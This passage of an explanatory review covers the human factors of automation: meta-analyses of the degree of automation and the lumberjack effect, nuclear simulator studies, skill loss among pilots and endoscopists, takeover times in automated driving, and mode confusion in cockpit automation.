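Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results are mixed. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues statistically pooled the results of 18 such experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage of a task or takes on later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, these might be drawing attention to a patient's symptoms, suggesting a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and delivering a drug through a pump.

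Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by people's results, then used Kendall's tau to calculate how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a higher result, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no pattern. The team counted conditions that did not differ significantly as tied.

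| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84 for both manual performance after the failure and situation awareness, close to the strongest results in the set.

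The evidence that automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it harms situation awareness or performance after a failure. The team used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. If automation made no difference, the chance of seeing such losses would be about 3% for performance after a failure and 5% for situation awareness. A two-sided test would double both figures, putting them above the usual 5% threshold, but the result for routine performance would remain far below it. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

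The meta-analysis also looked for a point at which the harm rises sharply, and placed it between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses the action. Among the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six had measured that performance, and both came from the research group of one of the meta-analysis's authors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, reports one of the two and notes a common assumption that a medium degree of automation gives the best compromise. The pooled results did not support this assumption, as each step up seemed to bring some benefit and some harm. If the boundary is real, people who may later have to choose actions alone should keep some part in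 choosing them while the automation is working.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three used a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures at four degrees of automation, from fully manual to highly automated.

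Each scenario began with a test of about half an hour on the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve failed to close. The procedure system could not go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to notice the fault and shut a second valve to block the line. A disturbance then made the plant use the relief system again, and later the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. A crew that had forgotten the valve, or never understood the fault, would lose coolant and see the temperature drop quickly.

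More automation had no measurable effect on how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the fault, or on their workload. Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction. The evidence for this increase was borderline when the researchers compared the four conditions (p = 0.05) and stronger when they tested for a steady trend (p = 0.01).

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four studies from nuclear simulators, including a 2002 experiment that other researchers had run for a different purpose. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. Experts examined the 17 most likely moments, and the researchers found none of the damage to performance that they had expected. In another study, mostly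 with engineers who worked alone, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure. The oldest study, from 1998, raised a more basic problem. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation, but when Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from technical records, they could get almost any order, depending on what they counted.

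### The argument over the stuck valve

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment could not test their claim. The valve had failed, but the procedure system that helped the crews was still available and giving correct advice. An aid that keeps working may well help people manage a fault elsewhere, and more automation may help more. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal operation came with losses after a failure. With eight crews, it might have missed a real difference.

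To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked the operators after each scenario how important eight readings, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and checked whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues also objected to this measure, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' ratings of their own experience showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too readily.

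Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the criticism that they had too little data by adding two more scenarios from the same series, which by their calculation gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect. They still found no significant effect of the degree of automation on the speed or quality of operators' responses (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They argued that the operators' ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. They also noted that the meta-analysis had included indirect signs of poor awareness, such as mistakes, while its defenders demanded a stricter measure from them.

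Endsley later agreed with Wickens and colleagues on most points but not on the first, arguing that a stuck valve that halts an automated procedure is representative of many real failures. Endsley also objected that every scenario included a stuck valve, so crews would hardly have been surprised after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution, shutting the second valve, was still far from obvious, and that some crews could not solve the scenario.

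The two sides also disagree about what an experiment can predict. In a separate reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory findings cannot predict how people will perform in a control room. Taken strictly, this argument would make it hard to learn anything general from their own simulator. A more modest version is persuasive, because a crew with years of training, written procedures and colleagues at the next desk can recover in ways that a student at a computer cannot.

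Small numbers make the comparison less certain on both sides. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small, and one study of military personnel had six participants. The meta-analysis also counted every statistically nonsignificant difference as zero. It recorded Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers as showing no effect on any measure, although the controllers tended to do somewhat better without the aid than with an unreliable one. A zero from such a study is weak evidence that professionals are unaffected.

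The valve experiment shows that heavy automation need not leave a trained crew helpless when equipment the automation depends on fails. It gives little information about cases where the automation itself gives bad advice. The student experiments remain the main evidence there, and they suggest a loss of performance of uncertain size. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, is more categorical, stating that people "cannot effectively overcome AI limits when out-of-the-loop". The control-room data don't support so strong a claim, but it may be closer to the truth for cars. A researcher in de Winter's group argues that trading control works in airliners because airlines select and train pilots, put two of them in the cockpit and give them checklists, and because pilots usually have more time. Most drivers have none of these advantages.

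### Skills that fade more slowly

An operator can lose track of a process within minutes, whereas the skill loss that Bainbridge described takes months or years. Better displays can restore an operator's understanding of the situation, but they do less for someone who sees what is wrong and has forgotten how to fix it.

Evidence on working professionals is scarce, as de Winter and colleagues pointed out, and much of it compares people who differ in more than how much they practise. They describe a 2016 simulator study in which short-haul airline pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew aircraft of different weight classes, and researchers could not tell whether the long-haul pilots had forgotten the skill or had never practised it as much.

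Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which flying skills airline pilots had kept. They had 16 pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised.

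The thinking required for manual flight had declined more. Pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The crew of Air France 447 faced that last task in 2009. The result fits the older laboratory finding that people forget procedures faster than tracking skills such as steering.

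Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep such skills by actively following the flight while the automation flies. But weaker skills may also make the flight harder to follow, and so make a pilot's mind wander more. The study tested 16 pilots once, which was not enough to tell these explanations apart. It also had no measure of the pilots' performance before they used automation, so some of the weaknesses may have been there all along.

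### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparent loss of skill among doctors. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, as part of a trial. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

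The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

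Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. They suggested that endoscopists who get used to the AI's help become less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

The study was observational and had no group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Critics suggested soon after publication that this heavier workload could explain the fall, since busier doctors may hurry or tire. The second period was also during a winter of the Covid pandemic, which may have affected which patients came in.

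The last row of the table is another reason for caution. In earlier trials, this kind of AI generally raised detection rates. Here, the rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the gap is small enough to be chance. If patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or doctors were under more pressure, detection would have dropped both with and without AI. A loss of skill could produce the same numbers only if it also affected examinations done with AI.

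Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to a green box marking each growth might search less carefully on days without it, and might need only a reminder, not retraining, to search as well as before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to start using AI later than others, then have all of them examine the same recorded videos unaided.

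### Stakes and months of use

Recorded videos and simulators let researchers give every participant the same problem, so they can trace a difference between groups to the automation each had used. The Polish study did not hold the problem constant in this way. Freezing the scene to ask what the operator knows is also only practical in a simulation.

The artificial setting can distort results in both directions. Without real danger, people may try less hard than they would at work. But people in a laboratory also know they are being watched and expect something to happen, and a pilot in a simulator has usually learned to wait for a failure. This alertness would make recovery look better than it is after an ordinary, dull shift.

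Long-term use is hard to reproduce in an experiment. The automation in these experiments fails within minutes or hours of a person's first use, sometimes several times in a session. Real systems may run for months before a person has to take over, which leaves time for trust to grow, attention to shift to other work and skills to fade. De Winter and colleagues say that some drivers who were used to Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared when they had to drive an ordinary car again, a reaction that an afternoon in a simulator would not have produced.

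Airlines could partly combine the two kinds of evidence. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked them to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow, at times for a whole departure or arrival. An airline could assign this extra practice to half of its crews at random and test everyone in a simulator a year later, to learn whether it prevents the lapses that Casner and colleagues found. The trial would also avoid the main obstacle to a proper experiment on skill loss, because no pilot would have to give up automation altogether.

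## Pooled driving studies of takeover time

Pilots usually have longer than drivers to recover when automation can no longer handle a situation. A driver at motorway speed has only seconds. Researchers have measured how long drivers need to take over in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. Many had only about 20 participants and a single kind of hazard, so several teams have pooled the results. The pooled results show which conditions slow people down, but estimating the slowest drivers' takeover times from averages requires extra assumptions.

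### Between the alarm and the first turn of the wheel

A driver has to notice a takeover request, look up at the road, move hands and feet to the controls, understand the scene, decide what to do and do it. Takeover time ends when the last step begins. The steps overlap, so a driver may reach for the wheel while still looking for the problem, and may still be working out the scene after starting to brake.

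Drivers usually put their hands on the wheel before they understand much about the situation on the road. Reaching for the wheel is a near-reflex that depends only on the alarm, but understanding takes longer when there is more to check, such as mirrors, a blind spot and the gap in the next lane.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alarm, especially when the arms had to move far.

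### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an early experiment on the length of the time budget. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. They told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. When the alarm sounded, the car in front swerved away and revealed a crash either five or seven seconds ahead. Each person received only one takeover request, so nobody could improve with practice. Another 13 people drove the same route by hand, with no alarm.

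| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Takeover buffer | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Acceleration while avoiding the crash, drivers taking over | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration while avoiding the crash, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two extra seconds responded about 0.8 seconds later and used the other 1.2 seconds for the manoeuvre. Their manoeuvres were still two to three times as harsh as those of the manual drivers. Three people in the five-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane. This caused no crashes because the researchers had left the middle lane empty, but it could have on a real motorway.

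After excluding four people who had noticed the crash early, Gold and colleagues had only 28 takeovers to analyse, and the difference in harshness between the two time budgets could be chance. They reported that the effects of automation were still visible at seven seconds, yet seven seconds became the customary budget in later experiments (Liang, 2026, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*). Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds. At 120 km/h a car covers 233 metres in seven seconds and 333 metres in ten, so a longer budget requires sensors or maps that reveal the problem from further away.

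### What lengthens and shortens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Near the low end, participants who only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average.

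Comparing averages across studies can mislead because they differ in many ways at once. The team therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where the researchers had changed only one thing.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | six or more |
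| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and idle | +1.19 s | four or five |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | four or five |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | four or five |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | four or five |

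The driver's activity mattered most when it occupied the hands. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, likewise found longer takeover times after activities that tie up the hands, block the view of the road or require a different kind of thinking from driving. Mental load alone seems to matter less. In the simulator experiment in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), conversation and a memory task had smaller effects on how people controlled the car than the type of hazard did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crashed vehicles.

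Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even though some experiments compared people in their early twenties with people around seventy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

Drivers with a longer time budget choose to take over more slowly than they could, checking their mirrors and adjusting their seating position first. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign. NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, reports that in a meta-analysis by its researchers Sekadakis and Yannis, shorter times were associated with harsher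 acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes.

The pooled average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for two reasons. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and a driver's second takeover is about a second faster than the first, but owners of a reliable car may go months between takeover requests. Some averages also leave out participants who never reacted.

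### Alarms, and what drivers do after them

A visual signal alone is a poor way to alert a driver who is watching a film, and it is easy to miss even when paired with a sound. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) gave 40 simulator drivers an auditory warning and an icon on the central screen, and half reported never seeing the icon. Vibration works well. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people often responded faster to vibration at the hands than in the seat.

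In the experiment by Favaro and colleagues, drivers had to take over and stay in their lane on an S-shaped curve. They drifted out of it in 69% of cases, yet all but one described the takeover as successful. Their largest drift averaged 3 feet at 55 miles per hour and 6.5 feet at 65. Most drivers first steered and accelerated, but about a third of those later remembered having braked. Interviews after a takeover are therefore weak evidence of what the driver did, and a quick first response does not mean the car is under control.

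Better alarms can make takeovers slower but safer. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, compared an ordinary interface with one that combined visual, auditory and haptic cues and adapted its feedback to the driver. With the adaptive interface, drivers recognised the request sooner but took longer to take over, and they had fewer close encounters. When a takeover is predictable well in advance, designers can also spread the request over several stages, as researchers did for motorway exits in *When there is no rush to take over*.

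### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

Drowsiness is a strong urge to sleep that dulls the senses and slows movement. Liang and colleagues distinguish it from fatigue, which can come from long passive monitoring, so a driver may be fatigued without being sleepy. Level 3 automation makes both more likely, but Zhang and colleagues could not compare the effect of drowsiness across studies because papers often did not record it.

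The closest evidence on sleeping drivers is that closed eyes added 1.19 seconds to takeover time, an estimate from four or five experiments, too few for the team's statistical test to count as reliable. Added to the overall average, it gives a takeover time of about 3.9 seconds, which is within a seven-second time budget. But people who close their eyes for an experiment expect an alarm. A person in deep sleep may not hear the first tone, and people woken from deep sleep can stay groggy for many minutes, far longer than any time budget in these studies. Such a driver may have no takeover time to record, and so be left out of the average.

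### A pooled analysis that points the other way

Sekadakis also derived an equation from the pooled studies that predicts average takeover time in seconds. Each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds, each year of average age adds 0.034, and Level 3 automation instead of Level 2 adds 0.31. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, subtracts 0.93. These effects are unsurprising. The equation also subtracts 0.68 seconds for each step up in traffic volume and adds 2.32 for urgency, both of which contradict the findings of Zhang and colleagues.

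The equation adds 0.90 seconds when a study had unequal numbers of men and women. That imbalance can't itself slow a driver, so the term must reflect some other difference between those studies and the rest, and the terms for traffic and urgency may too. Comparisons within one experiment are better evidence of causes. In an experiment by Körber and others that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. This supports the view that traffic slows people down, at least when the hazard is a blocked lane and the driver has to find a gap.

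The largest term, a reduction of 4.08 seconds, is for a variable that Sekadakis labels "Driver Alert". The variable probably records whether the car gave a warning, not how sleepy the driver was, because NRSO lists takeover alerts among the factors in the published paper.

### Takeovers on public roads

The largest set of road data comes from California, where companies were testing prototype self-driving cars. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) analysed test records from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the records covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The 1.14-second average comes from these records, compared with 2.72 seconds in published experiments.

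The twofold difference between simulator and California takeover times can't be attributed to simulation alone. The California drivers were supervising a prototype and had not been given a tablet to use. The manufacturers also reported the times themselves, under a state rule that *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) describes, and may not have started and stopped the clock at the same moments. Real danger may also speed people up. The California data don't separate these causes, so they are a better guide to professional test drivers than to owners.

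Ordinary people on real roads are harder to study. In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic*, 30 participants each received four takeover requests on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving in which they were free to do as they liked. They were already looking at the road ahead for 38% of the requests. Simulator experiments that require everyone to play a game may therefore overstate how distracted drivers are, though five minutes in an unfamiliar car shows little about how people behave once they are used to it. Most experiments also use emergencies. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023) instead studied non-emergency takeovers by 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco, in a car whose automation the researchers faked.

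### How long a budget researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and tabulated 11 experiments for which researchers had suggested time budgets, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. They subtracted each experiment's takeover time from its suggested budget and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, drivers need more than twice as long to act well as to begin acting.

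The six-second average has several weaknesses. It covers only ten of the eleven experiments, because the eleventh reported no takeover times. The individual buffers range from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds, and without the largest the average falls to 5.3. More importantly, in 8 of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those experiments could show that a budget was too short, but not that one was too long.

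A time budget that is too long may also cause trouble. A driver who looks up and sees a clear road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film. Liang and colleagues propose that as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, outcomes improve and then slowly get worse, in an upside-down U. They inferred this curve from the general pattern of the literature and did not fit it to data. Their "outcome" includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high past the peak. In one experiment, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, which is evidence against an early peak. Tanshi and Söffker found that the right budget also depends on speed, with seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

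### The drivers an average leaves out

Takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to make takeover times vary more between drivers.

The review by Liang and colleagues includes Körber's experiment, in which young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over (standard deviation 1.24) and had a seven-second budget. It also includes an experiment by Li and others, in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.84) in light traffic and without urgency.

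Suppose that takeover times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The centre μ and the spread σ of that curve come from the published mean and standard deviation:

σ² = ln(1 + (SD ÷ mean)²)

μ = ln(mean) − σ² ÷ 2

The share of drivers who need more than t seconds is the area under the bell curve more than (ln t − μ) ÷ σ standard deviations above its centre. For the young drivers, μ is 1.243 and σ is 0.330. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is 2.13 standard deviations above the centre, so 1.7% of young drivers would need more than 7 seconds.

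| Drivers who need more than | Young, on the phone, heavy traffic | Older, reading, light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 67% | 76% |
| 6 seconds | 5% | 16% |
| 7 seconds | 1.7% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | under 0.1% | 1% |

About 98% of the young drivers respond within a seven-second budget, but 67% need more than three seconds to respond, which leaves them less than four to act. In another experiment, by a team including Li, four seconds was the shortest buffer tested that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. By that standard, seven seconds is too short for most of the young drivers. A ten-second budget would leave 5% of the young drivers and 16% of the older ones with less than four seconds to act.

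These figures assume, among other things, that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that this shape fitted the averages of studies better than an ordinary bell curve did, which suggests but does not show that it fits individual drivers. With an ordinary bell curve, the share of older drivers who need more than ten seconds would be 0.1% instead of 1%. The 1.7% is also an extrapolation, because a young driver who took more than seven seconds would have hit the obstacle. The participants were volunteers in simulators who knew that a takeover request was likely.

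The most important assumption is that people would take just as long under a different time budget. The older drivers were in no hurry, and in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, takeovers without urgency take about 1.6 times as long as urgent ones. If the older drivers sped up by that factor, the share needing more than seven seconds would fall from 8% to about 0.6%. If the young drivers' budget were lengthened from seven seconds to ten, they would take over later, using up part of the extra time. The table is therefore best for comparing groups under similar conditions. Zhang and colleagues warn that their pooled data cannot establish what budget is safe, since crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

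### Budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed time budget long enough for the slowest driver would warn most people far earlier than they need. An adaptive time budget is the takeover time the car predicts for this driver in this situation, plus a buffer its designers set in advance. With a five-second buffer, a driver who is watching the road and should need two seconds gets a request seven seconds ahead, and one who is reading and should need four and a half gets nine and a half. The buffer also has to cover prediction errors. If the reader actually needs seven seconds, only two and a half seconds of the buffer remain.

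*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator experiment on the idea, with three traffic densities and three secondary tasks. The researchers examined which budgets and buffers drivers preferred across a range of takeover times, and proposed adding a "saturated" buffer, meaning one that has reached its ceiling, to the predicted time. How buffers should vary is unsettled. Liang and colleagues had found signs in earlier experiments that slower drivers need longer buffers as well as longer takeover times. If so, a fixed buffer would still give too little time to the people the method is meant to help.

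The car needs several kinds of information to predict takeover time. Radar, laser sensors and satellite positioning provide data on the traffic and the road. Sensors in the wheel and pedals show whether the driver is physically ready, and a cabin camera shows where the driver is looking. The camera can fail in poor light or when its view is blocked. Liang and colleagues describe visual attention as ready for use in one place but as still an emerging measure in another. Past records or a questionnaire can supply the driver's habits and experience, but not how tired the driver is today. Heart-rate monitors might reveal mental load, though movement disturbs their readings.

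The experiment by Azimi and colleagues suggests that the prediction also depends on the hazard. A car that requests a takeover because it cannot interpret a scene would have to estimate how long a person will take to interpret it. Takeover time is easier to predict for a scheduled handover than for a surprise. Liang limits the method to planned takeovers, such as those for the end of an automated stretch of motorway, roadworks or bad weather that the car can detect early. When an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, there is no spare time to allocate, and the car needs to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre itself.

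Zhang and colleagues recommend improvements that don't require the car to predict anything about its driver: training people to take over, building longer-range sensors, and banning handheld devices wherever takeovers can be urgent. A driver watching a film on a mounted screen at least has both hands free.

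## Aviation accident reports on mode confusion

In a takeover experiment, an alarm makes it clear that the driver must take over. Airline pilots are less certain when they must do so, because an airliner's automation has many settings between fully manual and fully automatic and switches between some of them by itself. A pilot who is mistaken about the current setting may believe the automation is still doing the job and not take control.

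### How pilots lose track of the mode

A mode is a state of a machine that determines what an input does. On a keyboard, the A key types a small letter or a capital depending on caps lock. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as doing what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds to the same input differently in different modes, so neither "human error" nor "machine failure" describes it well.

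Mode confusion in a cockpit often starts when the automation changes mode without a command from the pilot, for example because the aircraft has reached its selected altitude or because the pilot's settings are about to take it outside its speed limits. The display marks the change with a few letters among many others. Pilots work from a mental model that is simpler than the real system. If that model doesn't include the change, they carry on as if the old mode still applied and notice nothing wrong until the aircraft does something unexpected.

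Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported three studies of airline pilots using the flight management system, the computer that steers an aircraft along a programmed route. In the first, they sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Among the 19 who had flown a similarly computerised cockpit before, 42% agreed.

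In 28 of the reports, pilots described being surprised by mode changes that nobody had commanded. The most common involved vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot sets. If that rate pushes the airspeed out of its target range, the system automatically switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically. Another 54 reports concerned data entry. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use, and an entry that one version accepted could fail on another.

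Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in a simulator. The crews soon learned recipes for standard tasks, but had trouble when a situation did not match a recipe. One pilot could explain what the automatic throttle did during a normal takeoff but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Finally, 20 experienced pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included the situations that had caused trouble in the first two studies. The pilots could make the system work in standard conditions, but they had gaps in their understanding that could matter in an unusual situation when time was short.

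*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA study, attributes mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what the system does in it, and predicting what will come next. These correspond closely to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the machine itself. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that each added mode gives operators more to know and keep track of, and that designers have often added modes without helping operators do either.

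### Finding the confusion by calculation

Designers can search for mode confusion before anyone flies the aircraft. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes one method. An analyst draws a state diagram of the machine, showing its modes and the events that switch between them, and a second diagram of a pilot's plausible mental model of the machine. A program then runs both diagrams through the same events, in every possible order, and looks for a point where they disagree.

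Take an invented autothrottle, a device that moves an aircraft's thrust levers with motors. It has four modes:

- In OFF, the pilot sets the thrust.
- In SPEED, the motors move the levers to hold a chosen speed.
- In DESCENT, the motors pull the levers back to idle so that the aircraft can lose height, but add power if the speed falls too low.
- In HOLD, the motors let go, and the levers stay where the pilot left them whatever happens to the speed.

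| Event | From OFF | From SPEED | From DESCENT | From HOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses AUTO | SPEED | SPEED | SPEED | SPEED |
| Pilot presses DESCEND | OFF | DESCENT | DESCENT | DESCENT |
| Pilot moves the levers by hand | OFF | SPEED | HOLD | HOLD |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | OFF | SPEED | SPEED | HOLD |
| Pilot presses OFF | OFF | OFF | OFF | OFF |

The pilot's mental model has only two states, "protected" and "unprotected". In this model, only pressing AUTO starts speed protection and only pressing OFF ends it. The model is reasonable because the autothrottle is in SPEED for most of the flight, and in that mode the motors undo any movement of the levers. The two diagrams agree if the pilot believes the speed is protected exactly when the machine is in SPEED or DESCENT.

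| Step | Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | OFF | Unprotected | Yes |
| 1 | Pilot presses AUTO | SPEED | Protected | Yes |
| 2 | Pilot presses DESCEND | DESCENT | Protected | Yes |
| 3 | Pilot moves the levers by hand | HOLD | Protected | No |

Four modes and two beliefs make eight combinations, but only four can occur from this starting point. In one of those four, the pilot believes the speed is protected when it is not, and three ordinary actions are enough to get there. The designer can remove this combination by changing one entry in the table, so that moving the levers in DESCENT leads to SPEED. Training is a harder remedy because the pilot has to distinguish SPEED from DESCENT to predict what a lever movement will do, even though both modes protect the speed. A mental model that is always right therefore needs all four modes. If a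 light came on whenever the speed was unprotected, the pilot would not need to make this prediction.

Rushby applied the method to a surprise that occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain was climbing in an MD-88 with the autopilot set to level off at 5,000 feet. At about 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button to climb at a steady airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot began preparing to level off and cancelled the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet, since it was already acting on it. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This took the autopilot out of its levelling mode, with no instruction left to stop the climb. The only warning was a small window on the display going blank. The captain noticed on passing 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm") and levelled off at about 5,500.

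In Rushby's model, the pilot assumes that an altitude limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. A program compared this assumption with a simplified autopilot and found a sequence of events in which the autopilot did not behave as the pilot expected. Rushby did not know whether the simplified autopilot matched the real one, and presented the analysis as a demonstration of the method.

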